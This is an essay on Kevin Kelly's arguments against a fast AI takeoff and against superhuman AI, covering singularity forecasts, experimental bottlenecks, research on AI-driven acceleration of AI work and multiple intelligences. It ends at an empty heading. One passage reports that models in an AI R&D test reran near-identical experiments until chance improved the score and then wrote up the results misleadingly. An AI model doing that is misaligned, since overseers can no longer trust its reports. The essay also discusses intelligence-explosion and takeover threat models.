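# Kevin Kelly's case against superhuman AI and a fast takeoff

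## Kevin Kelly and the forecasts he set out to answer

Kevin Kelly (born 1952) is an American writer and editor best known for co-founding the technology magazine Wired. Since 2006 he has argued that artificial intelligence will bring neither a sudden leap in progress nor a single machine mind superior to ours. He still expects a great deal from AI, and most of his readers know him as an optimist about technology. He disputes forecasts that machines will soon improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows.

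In the 1980s Kelly edited the Whole Earth Catalog, a guide to tools and ideas that came out of the Californian counterculture, and in 1993 he became Wired's founding editor. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, credits him with helping to combine environmentalism and techno-futurism into a worldview that influenced generations of founders and engineers. Kelly is still Wired's Senior Maverick, a title with no duties, according to his home page, *Over the long term, the future is decided by optimists* (2026). He also co-founded the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on the scale of centuries and millennia.

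Most of Kelly's writing on AI appeared first on his blog, The Technium. He coined the name for all technology seen as a single self-reinforcing system with tendencies of its own. In a 2007 talk for the website Edge, *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, he described this system as a dominant force in culture and complained that nobody had a good theory of it. His attempt at one became *What Technology Wants* (2010), and *The Inevitable* (2016) applied the theme to AI.

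### Many simple parts

Much of Kelly's later reasoning draws on an idea from his book *Out of Control* (1994): many parts following local rules can together produce an ability that none of them has alone, without a central controller. This is usually called emergence. Kelly's examples include beehives and groups of simple robots. A swarm of bees, for instance, settles on a nest site even though no single bee compares all the possible sites.

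Kelly revisited the book in *Still Out of Control* (June 2026). He regrets its title but retracts nothing of substance, and he calls neural networks "the prime example" of the bottom-up systems he had described. They fit that description in that each unit does a simple calculation, and an ability such as translation lies in a vast number of connection strengths that no programmer chose by hand. They fit less well in that one overall measure of error drives the adjustment of every connection during training, which is far more central direction than a beehive has. Kelly adds that these networks worked better than anyone predicted, but that most of the puzzles he listed in 1994 remain. He writes that people still do not know how to build systems that raise their own complexity, and that although "we seem close", no AI can yet make itself smarter.

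Emergence fits Kelly's view that progress comes from many parts with no one directing them. But it also complicates his doubts about sudden change, because if abilities arise that no designer planned, it is harder to rule out an unwelcome surprise from the next, larger system.

Between 2005 and 2007 he applied the same idea to the internet. His Wired essay "We Are the Web" (2005) described the network as one planet-sized computer, comparable in complexity to a brain, and he later called it the One Machine. The summary of his talk *Technium Unbound* (2014) still describes a superorganism of phones, chips and six billion human minds, and calls this "more than just a metaphor". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked such thinking in his essay "Digital Maoism" (2006). He argued that the internet's value lies in the people it connects, and that treating the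 network as an entity with something to tell us belittles those people and excuses the crowd from the standards we would apply to an author. Kelly conceded part of this, and in his 2026 rereading he allows that a fully decentralised system may not be enough, though he still thinks it is usually the best place to start.

### The singularity and its neighbours

Kelly learned early of the forecasts he later set out to answer. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented *Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA symposium. That winter, a slightly changed version ran in Whole Earth Review, a magazine Kelly had once edited. Vinge predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, a change he compared to the rise of human life on Earth. Kelly interviewed him for Wired in 1995. In a passage kept in Elon University's archive of early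 internet predictions, Vinge reasons that once machines are as smart as humans, it is a small step to machines that are smarter, and that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The singularity is this supposed future point, at which self-improving machines make progress so fast that no one can foresee what follows.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, described the mechanism behind a fast takeoff in 1964, before it had that name. He wrote that since designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed every human at such work could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI designs a better one. The blogger jefftk (2026) returned to Good's paper in November, in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that such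 an explosion will start in 2027.

A fast takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability within days, weeks or months. One of these developments could happen without the others, though people often treat them as the same. Machines could improve one another over many decades, which would be Good's process without a fast takeoff. AI that never redesigns itself could also change society beyond recognition.

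In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and computer scientist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential growth of computing and other information technologies to predict that the singularity would arrive in 2045. In an endorsement printed in the book's front matter, Kelly called its claims "outrageous" and said he suspected it would be among the most cited books of the decade. He published his objections a few months later.

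### Why an exponential is always about to take off

Kelly's post *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) points out that an exponential curve appears to rise steeply just ahead, whichever year it is viewed from. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles ten times in twenty years, so it always ends that period at 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, times its starting level. Suppose the quantity stood at 1 in 1990. An observer that year would see a steep rise ahead, to 1,024 in 2010. By 2010, that growth would look flat to the observer, and a new steep rise would lie ahead, to 1,048,576 in 2030.

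Charts encourage people to place the singularity in their own time. If a quantity doubles every two years, the last two years on an ordinary scale account for half the height of the curve, so it seems to go vertical at the right-hand edge, whatever year the chart ends. Kelly later added an illustration by Philip Winston, who extended such a curve by ten years at a time and redrew it. Each extension shrinks the old peak to one thirty-second of the new height. Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had plotted progress in 1800, Franklin's chart would also have put the singularity in his own day.

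Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is "not a discrete event", but argued that what matters is the level the curve has reached. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists took any interest. Ten years later, growth from 10 million to 80 million nodes changed daily life, although both increases were three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic chart.

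This reply largely succeeds. An exponential has no special point, but it crosses any fixed level at a definite date, and some levels matter for reasons unrelated to the curve. Kurzweil chose the computing power needed to reproduce the working of a human brain, which he estimated at 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second. He may have chosen the wrong threshold, but Kelly's argument only refutes people who read a date off the bend in a chart, and Kurzweil did not base his case on that.

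The curve also may not be exponential. DavidSJ, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *The Singularity Is Always Near*, objected that in mathematical models of the singularity, the growth rate itself rises. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years. The tenth doubling ends a day or two before the four-year mark, and an observer at any point along the way would calculate the same end date. Physical limits would stop any real process short of infinity, but a curve of this kind does have a special point, and an intelligence explosion could follow one if each generation of AI shortened the wait for the next.

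Kelly had a better objection to that feedback in the same post. He argued that to start the chain, humans must be clever enough to build a mind that is smarter than they are and can itself build a smarter one. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but still cannot make a mind cleverer than its own. Perhaps humans can only imagine other minds, or can copy their own intelligence without improving on it much. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack the means to create technology, whereas people were already modelling parts of the brain, and he expected them to work out the principles of its several hundred regions within about twenty years. Those twenty years have passed, and the brain is not close to being understood in such detail. AI has advanced mainly by training networks on data, so the failed forecast does little to support Kelly's side either. "Thinkism" (2008), Kelly's next major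 essay, is about how much extra intelligence would shorten the wait between generations.

### A change of regime

Kelly's 2006 post ends by granting that a "phase shift" is real and coming, but says it will be "imperceptible to us during the transition". He compares it to the invention of language, which no speaker could have noticed as it happened. The comparison depends on the change being slow, since language presumably took many generations to form. If a change of similar size took only a few years, people would live through it during their working lives and could compare it with the previous decade.

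When Kelly reposted the essay in early 2026, he wrote in a new preface that the singularity is "an ongoing illusion" that will always seem about to happen, even if the shift has already passed. A reader commenting on the Substack version argued that phase transitions are not about rates, because the underlying quantity can change smoothly while the rules that organise everything else change abruptly, as when water warms steadily and then boils. Rescaling the axes does not remove that abrupt change.

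Kelly evidently wrote the answer himself, since its writer admits making the essay's error, and he accepts this point in full. He says that the idea of a phase transition had become conflated with an intelligence explosion as the means of reaching it, and that the two need to be separated. He then agrees that "we could have a phase transition any day now", which is a considerable concession. It leaves the 2006 argument with a warning about charts and a doubt about the particular mechanism that Good described. Anyone who worries about abrupt change from AI by some other route can accept both.

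### The date and the forecaster

Kelly's other early objection concerned the people who make these forecasts. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers expected the technology to arrive just in time to save them. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Kelly quotes in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), she plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched in every case. Maes gave a talk about this but never wrote it up, and she did not keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau had seen a similar hope attached to other technologies, so Kelly named a law after them both. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person who makes them.

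Kelly collected the singularity predictions he could find and reported that in half of them, the forecaster would live to see the singularity, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. Half is weak support for a law about "most" predictions, and a 100-year lifespan is a generous assumption. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law systematically. Of 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, they used the 55 for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. If people place AI at the very end of their lives, the predicted dates should cluster around their expected dates of death. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of those dates, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the law. They found more evidence of a tendency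 to place AI 16 to 25 years away, as 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions did.

The test fits Maes's observation better than Kelly's wording. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years satisfies Kelly's law, but so does almost any young person who makes a near-term forecast, whatever the motive. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* checks for that motive. If fear of death shaped the dates, older forecasters should expect AI noticeably sooner. In a later version of the same dataset, the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was -0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts allows that the law might still hold for mind uploading or the singularity, which promise an escape from death more directly than human-level AI does.

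In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers assess predictions from one of Kurzweil's earlier books. They found the predictions surprisingly good, though Kurzweil's own scoring of them was very inaccurate.

Kelly also helped to build a more useful check on forecasters. On Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, people put their names and money behind predictions, and the winnings go to charity. In the first wager, *Bet 1* (2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The total stakes of $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. To pass the test, a computer must pass for a human in conversation by text. The rules in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002)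 are demanding, with three judges each interviewing the computer and three human rivals for two hours apiece. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) and their supporters later put up $500,000 against Elon Musk's forecast of human-level AI by 2029. Kelly offered in 2022 to host that bet alongside Kapor's, but Musk had not replied to the challenge.

The Kapor wager still had no declared winner in April 2026. Barnett (2020) posed the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users in October 2025 gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

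## Can intelligence speed up discovery without experiments?

Kelly argues that machines smarter than people would not necessarily speed up everything else. In *Thinkism* (2008), he supposes that Kurzweil is right about the date and that a smarter-than-human AI appears on Kurzweil's birthday in 2045. He expects "not much" to happen the next day. He sees nothing in physics or in the human mind to prevent such an AI, and he thinks it could well arrive long before 2045.

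Kelly attacks a scenario from people who expect a singularity. In it, a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It emails orders to several laboratories and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building better machines. Kelly says this confuses intelligence with work. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that problems remain unsolved only for lack of intelligence.

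### The case from calendar time

Kelly argues that nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading everything published so far, because the necessary data are missing. Collecting them requires experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism doesn't speed up when the experimenter thinks faster. Kelly calls this calendar time. He makes the same argument about physics, saying that without a particle collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's "will know nothing new".

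Kelly expects scientists to simulate cells, but says this wouldn't remove the need for experiments, because they would have to test the simulations against real cells, at the speed of real cells. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) he adds that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

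That is probably true of a complete copy, but few questions need one. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead in a fraction of a second, ignoring nearly everything about the Moon except its motion. In biology, researchers seldom know beforehand which details they can ignore. A reader of Kelly's Substack reissue of *Thinkism* points out that economists and biologists already experiment on "digital twins", detailed models of real systems, and argues that such experiments are a kind of thinking. The reader also grants that a model is not the same as the system it represents. Once a model has passed its tests, it can answer many later questions quickly, so the time that real-world experiments take limits discovery most in areas nobody has yet modelled well.

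In the 2017 essay, Kelly also applies the argument to AI research, and so to an intelligence explosion. He says nobody knows whether thinking about intelligence is enough to create more of it, and that inventing new kinds of mind will also take data, experiments, and trial and error. If he is right, the feedback loop that Good described includes a slow step.

Kelly expects AI to accelerate discovery "significantly", though he rules out instant results. A tenfold acceleration would fit his argument and would still transform medicine within a decade.

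### Missed clues and better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), the fullest direct reply to Kelly, separates the question of how much data a mind needs to reach a given conclusion from the question of whether experiments can go faster.

The essay argues that a better mind would find a good deal that humans have overlooked in what they already know. It lists inventions that people could have made long before they did. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented flight with people aboard came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell until the seventeenth century. The essay also describes a portrait of Napoleon reduced to 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information, which half the people in one study still recognised.

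The historical cases show that discoveries are sometimes delayed for lack of an idea, but they were chosen in hindsight and leave out the ideas that seemed just as good and turned out to be false. *Think Twice* itself mentions the theory of the classical elements, which clever people believed for thousands of years, and credits the scientific method with ending that kind of stagnation. But much of what was new in the method was a commitment to experiment, which supports Kelly's case. The Napoleon portrait has a similar problem. People can identify him from 42 pixels because they have seen pictures of him many times before, so they already have most of the information.

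The essay does better on the second problem. It proposes running experiments faster, making them smaller, running many at once and choosing them more carefully. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand.

*Think Twice* supports this with a list of machine advantages from a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. An AI could use more hardware than fits in a skull, send signals faster than nerves do, and carry out long chains of steps that neurons are too slow for. Its owners could copy and edit it, its copies could share one goal, and it could reason more consistently than people. Most of these advantages make thinking faster or better, which Kelly already grants. Copying and shared goals matter more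 here, because thousands of identical researchers could plan and run a large programme of experiments without the usual coordination problems.

The essay then overreaches when it says that a superintelligence's calendar might run in microseconds instead of months. A thousand twelve-week experiments run side by side still take twelve weeks. Parallel work helps when the experiments are independent, but much less when each one depends on the result of the last.

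### Amodei's bottlenecks

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He has a commercial interest in people believing this, but he also describes what would limit the speedup.

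He borrows from economics the idea that an extra unit of one input is worth little when another is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Intelligence, he suggests, runs short of five things:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at a fixed rate and many experiments must follow one another;
- data, as in particle physics, where he gives nearly the same example as Kelly;
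- predictability, because some systems are chaotic and even a very powerful AI could forecast them only slightly further ahead;
- permission and cooperation from people, including the rules for clinical trials;
- room within the laws of physics.

Much of this list is consistent with Kelly's argument. Amodei disagrees with him about how far intelligence can eventually get around these obstacles, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talent could increase their rate tenfold, because the same few people make them repeatedly and often could have made them earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system,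 since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.

CRISPR is a better example than the balloon because it is recent and comes from the field in question, but it still shows only that one good idea came late. Amodei himself is "very skeptical" of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments must happen in sequence and cannot all succeed the first time. In a later interview, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would do much better at such work than 100 million geniuses. A commenter in the online discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* finds Amodei too cautious. The commenter asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way round these bottlenecks when AI would apply more intellectual labour to them than civilisation has ever spent on any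 topic.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a project takes ten years, with four years of thinking and six years of experiments that must be done one after another.

| Illustration | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 1.5 days | 6 years | about 6 years | 1.7 times |
| The same, with a third of the experiments | 1.5 days | 2 years | about 2 years | 5 times |
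| The same, with a sixth of the experiments | 1.5 days | 1 year | about 1 year | 10 times |

Once thinking takes only a day and a half, speeding it up further achieves nothing. All further gains come from running fewer experiments one after another, or quicker ones. Kelly's argument concerns the second row. Amodei's forecast for biology roughly matches the last row, and *Think Twice* predicts gains far beyond it. They disagree about how far intelligence can replace experiments, and the answer may differ by field.

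### Mathematics

Thinkism works in mathematics because a proof needs no laboratory and nearly all the time goes into thinking. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

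The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map must reverse it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved it in three or more dimensions. Checking a counterexample means calculating the determinant once and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called this counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

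Pure thought could have produced both answers eighty or more years earlier, but experts had missed them. This supports *Think Twice* much more strongly than ancient balloons do. It also contradicts Kelly's statement that without experiments an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results", at least in subjects where a thought can be the result. His own examples were cells, fusion and particles, and we can learn little about those from these proofs.

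### Proteins and medicines

Proteins test the argument more closely, because the scenario that Kelly mocked in 2008 began with them. In 2020, long before anyone claimed to have a superintelligence, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a natural protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It can predict in minutes a shape that used to take a laboratory months or years to determine. But its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971. As with the Napoleon portrait, the system could answer quickly from little new data because it had learned from a great deal of earlier data. Kelly was right that the knowledge came from experiments, but AlphaFold now saves other scientists from having to do many new ones.

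OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) went beyond predicting proteins to designing them. Its general-purpose models designed new proteins meant to attach to chosen targets, and specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

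About eight in nine of the models' designs failed, and only laboratory tests could show which ones worked. If each design has an independent 11% chance of success, testing 26 of them gives a 95% chance of at least one success. With a chance of one in a thousand per design, the same odds would require about 3,000 tests. Better thinking therefore eliminates more than 99% of the experiments. It saves far less calendar time, because a robotic laboratory can run experiments in parallel and test 3,000 designs in a couple of batches. A protein that binds still needs much more work before it can become a medicine.

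Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, shows how long it can take to test a drug designed with AI. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. Getting from the target to a candidate for testing took about 18 months, ending in early 2021. The first results on whether the drug might help patients came in November 2024. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Larger trials are needed to settle whether the drug works, and longer ones to show whether it prolongs life.

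If AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, those results would still have arrived nearly four years later, which is close to the second row of the table. But each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. Safety tests, approvals, recruitment and analysis took up much of the remaining time, and the speed of cell biology doesn't determine how long those steps take. Kelly's argument from metabolism therefore explains less of the delay than it first seems to. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so detecting their effect takes a great many patients.

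Ageing is the hardest case for him because it happens over decades. He hopes for chemical markers that would show early whether a treatment is slowing it. Researchers would first have to establish that the markers predict longer life, which also takes calendar time.

### AI research

AI experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells, and faster chips or more efficient software shorten the experiments. Kelly's extension of his thinkism argument to AI research therefore needs separate evidence on whether limited computing power, or compute, holds back AI researchers as metabolism holds back biologists.

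Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method by themselves. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Each had to improve on a strong existing method, and the test compared their gains with that of a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it also slowed training, and accounting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results misleadingly.

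Newer models still fell short of the human paper, even though they had probably read it in training. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique and gave up after several experiments went badly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), which summarises two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, reports a similar gap between performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended research. Agents did all the engineering on the questions behind two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

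These failures support Kelly's case less than they seem to, because the agents had thousands of dollars' worth of experiments available and used them badly. They lacked good judgement, which a better model might have. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those of a year ago.

AI working alongside people has done much more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied research inside Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities there have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it going further. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*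 (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that researchers with more ideas need more compute to test them, so a company whose staff get help from AI will buy more. Counting that extra compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

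Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes the work of AI as well as people. With compute held fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times the labour, since 3.5^0.55 is roughly 2. A thousand times the labour would make progress about 45 times faster. In the ten-year project, thinking a thousand times faster made the work only 1.7 times faster. The results differ so widely because labour can replace compute without limit in this equation, whereas thinking can't replace any experiments in the second row of the table. We can't tell from a twofold acceleration which assumption is closer to the truth at a factor of a thousand.

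Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He thinks the doubling rules out the view that compute was already a tight limit, but not the more plausible view that it will become one later. Some improvements may also appear only in larger training runs, which would make progress depend on the supply of chips.

Kelly's 2017 claim is still literally true, since nobody at Anthropic is improving AI by thought alone. But it is now a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because AI helps to design and run the necessary experiments, and the need for them has not so far prevented research from speeding up.

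### A deciding result

A good test would hold the amount of experimentation fixed while intelligence rises, which is fairly easy to do in AI research. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its test, and it could give each new generation of models the same 3,000 processor hours and compare their results with a human invention they have not seen. If the models' gain climbs from 15% of the human gain to well over 100%, intelligence is replacing experiments, and an intelligence explosion on a limited supply of chips becomes much more credible. If it levels off while the same models keep improving at mathematics, which requires no experiments, then the need for experiments is a real bottleneck, as Kelly argues.

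The test of Kelly's argument in medicine is the number of successive rounds of experiments between choosing a drug target and showing that patients live longer or better. Kelly would be largely right if AI produced many more promising molecules but each still needed about as many rounds as before. He would be wrong about biology if drugs for hard diseases began to succeed after one or two rounds, or if a model of the human body predicted trial results so reliably that regulators stopped requiring some trials.

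## Can a machine be smarter than humans overall?

Kelly's argument about experiments still allows one mind to be smarter than another. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), on The Technium, he denies that the comparison makes sense. He lists five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover and opposes each with a "heresy" of his own:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, which makes it meaningless to call anything "smarter than humans".
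2. Human minds are specialised, and AI minds will be too.
3. Cost will limit the imitation of human thinking in other materials.
4. The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

The fifth is his case against thinkism. The other four concern what a superhuman mind would be and whether anyone could build one.

### Many dimensions

Kelly objects to treating intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal near the bottom, a genius near the top and a future AI far above both. If that were right, he says, biologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and they can't. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly sees every mind as a bundle of abilities, and he expects each AI to be better than people at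 some things and worse at others, as calculators already are.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017), a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He left open whether machine intelligence has one dimension or many, but said "smarter than humans" could be meaningful either way. He gave the example of centre fielders in baseball, who need to run, throw, and hit with both accuracy and power. These are separate skills, but every major league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them.

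Some invented scores show when this reply works:

| | Memory | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Machine A | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Machine B | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Machine A beats the person at every ability, so it wins whatever weight each ability gets. The ranking of Machine B and the person depends on the weights. With equal weights, Machine B wins by 20 to 15, but if planning counts four times as much as each of the other two abilities, the person wins by 30 to 29.

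Kelly is right about Machine B, but his argument about dimensions doesn't rule out Machine A. To rule it out, he relies on a forecast that "no one entity will do all we do better", which he supports by pointing out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But horses lost nearly all their work even though no single machine could do everything a horse did.

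The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that a machine needn't surpass people in every dimension. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would therefore be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. Like Machine B, people are ahead in the abilities that decided who controls the land.

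Russell doesn't say which abilities those are. Language and the habit of building on what earlier generations learned presumably mattered most, and an AI could be ahead of people in many abilities without being ahead in the ones that decide a conflict. But researchers would have to compare machines with people ability by ability to find out whether it was, and calling the overall comparison meaningless doesn't help with that.

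### Trade-offs

Kelly's second claim is that there are no general minds. Human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and he places it in a corner of the space of possible minds. He adds the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise everything at once. A mind built to do everything would be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many jobs and very good at none. In the Voices in AI podcast interview *A Conversation with Kevin Kelly*, he compares the search for general intelligence to trying to make a "general purpose organism".

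These trade-offs are strict only when resources are fixed. With a given engine, a designer has to choose between speed and load, but a lorry is both faster and stronger than a donkey. The human brain runs on about 25 watts, by Kelly's figure, and has to fit in a skull, while a data centre has neither limit. The maxim gives a reason to expect specialised AIs to beat general ones with the same resources, but we can't infer from it how a general AI with far more resources would compare with a person. Felten makes the related point that a superintelligence "only needs to outperform us". It needn't be perfectly general, human-like or unlimited, so superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true.

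Kelly also said in the interview that all the impressive AI of the previous five years had synthesised only one type of cognition, perception. The same broad method, training neural networks on data, has since produced systems that write software and prove theorems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, abilities that look separate can have a common source, although they may not all develop to the same degree.

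### Thinking in silicon

People who expect a singularity often argue that a computer could do anything a brain does because all computers are equivalent. They rely on the Church–Turing thesis from the 1930s. As Kelly puts it, all computation is equivalent given infinite memory and time. His third claim is that real computers have neither. A silicon copy of a brain that took a century over each thought would be equivalent only in theory. Kelly concludes that a mind has to run on something very like human tissue to think very like a human at a reasonable speed and cost.

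Kelly had found the same thesis exciting fifteen years earlier. In *God Is the Machine*, Kelly (2002) explores the idea that the universe is a computer. He supposes that computation can describe all things, that all things can compute, and that "all computation is one". As evidence for the second supposition, he mentions a working computer that the engineer Danny Hillis built from Tinkertoys. He also reports a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that if computing power kept doubling every two years, computers would use all the energy in the universe in about 600 years. Kelly took this to prove that in the long term, "there is nothing theoretical to stop the expansion of computers".

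The two essays don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is about what is possible in principle and the second about what is feasible in practice. But in 2002 Kelly mentioned the infinite memory only in passing, and by 2017 it was his main objection.

Kelly is right that speed matters, but a machine can outdo people without copying the way they think. He makes this point himself when he notes that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. He calls this "alien flying", and aeroplanes fly much faster than any bird.

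### How far away is the limit?

Kelly's fourth claim is that reasoning must have a limit, because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity has one. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" he asks. Russell lists the argument that nothing physical is infinite among those that "hardly merit refutation", without naming Kelly as a source. A limit matters only if it is close to the level of human reasoning. The speed of light is a limit, for example, but it is tens of millions of times faster than a sprinter.

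Kelly's suggestion that humans may already be near the limit also conflicts with his first claim. If squirrels, calculators and search engines exceed people in some dimensions, people are not at the maximum in those dimensions. He gives no reason to think that planning or scientific judgement is different.

### Artificial aliens

As an alternative to the superhuman machine, Kelly (2015) argued in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* that the most important thing about thinking machines is that they will think differently from us. One of his examples was Facebook software that could pick out one person's face from some three billion. He also argued that when everyone is connected, new ways of thinking are worth more than extra speed, and that physicists will probably need other kinds of mind to understand quantum gravity and dark matter.

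The 2017 essay lists 26 possible kinds of mind. They include a slow one with a vast memory, a perfectly logical one without emotions, and a hive of very smart minds that doesn't know it is a hive. Kelly expects "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", meaning a burst of new kinds of mind, none of them superior to all the others.

Kelly's list includes a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. This is Good's intelligence explosion. Kelly had also written in 2015 that people might have to invent intermediate intelligences to help design others that people could not design alone. So his list includes the machine that worries AI-risk writers, and the other 25 kinds don't make it safer unless they can restrain it. Calling one mind "greater" than another is also awkward for him, since it implies that at least some minds can be ranked.

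### One factor or several

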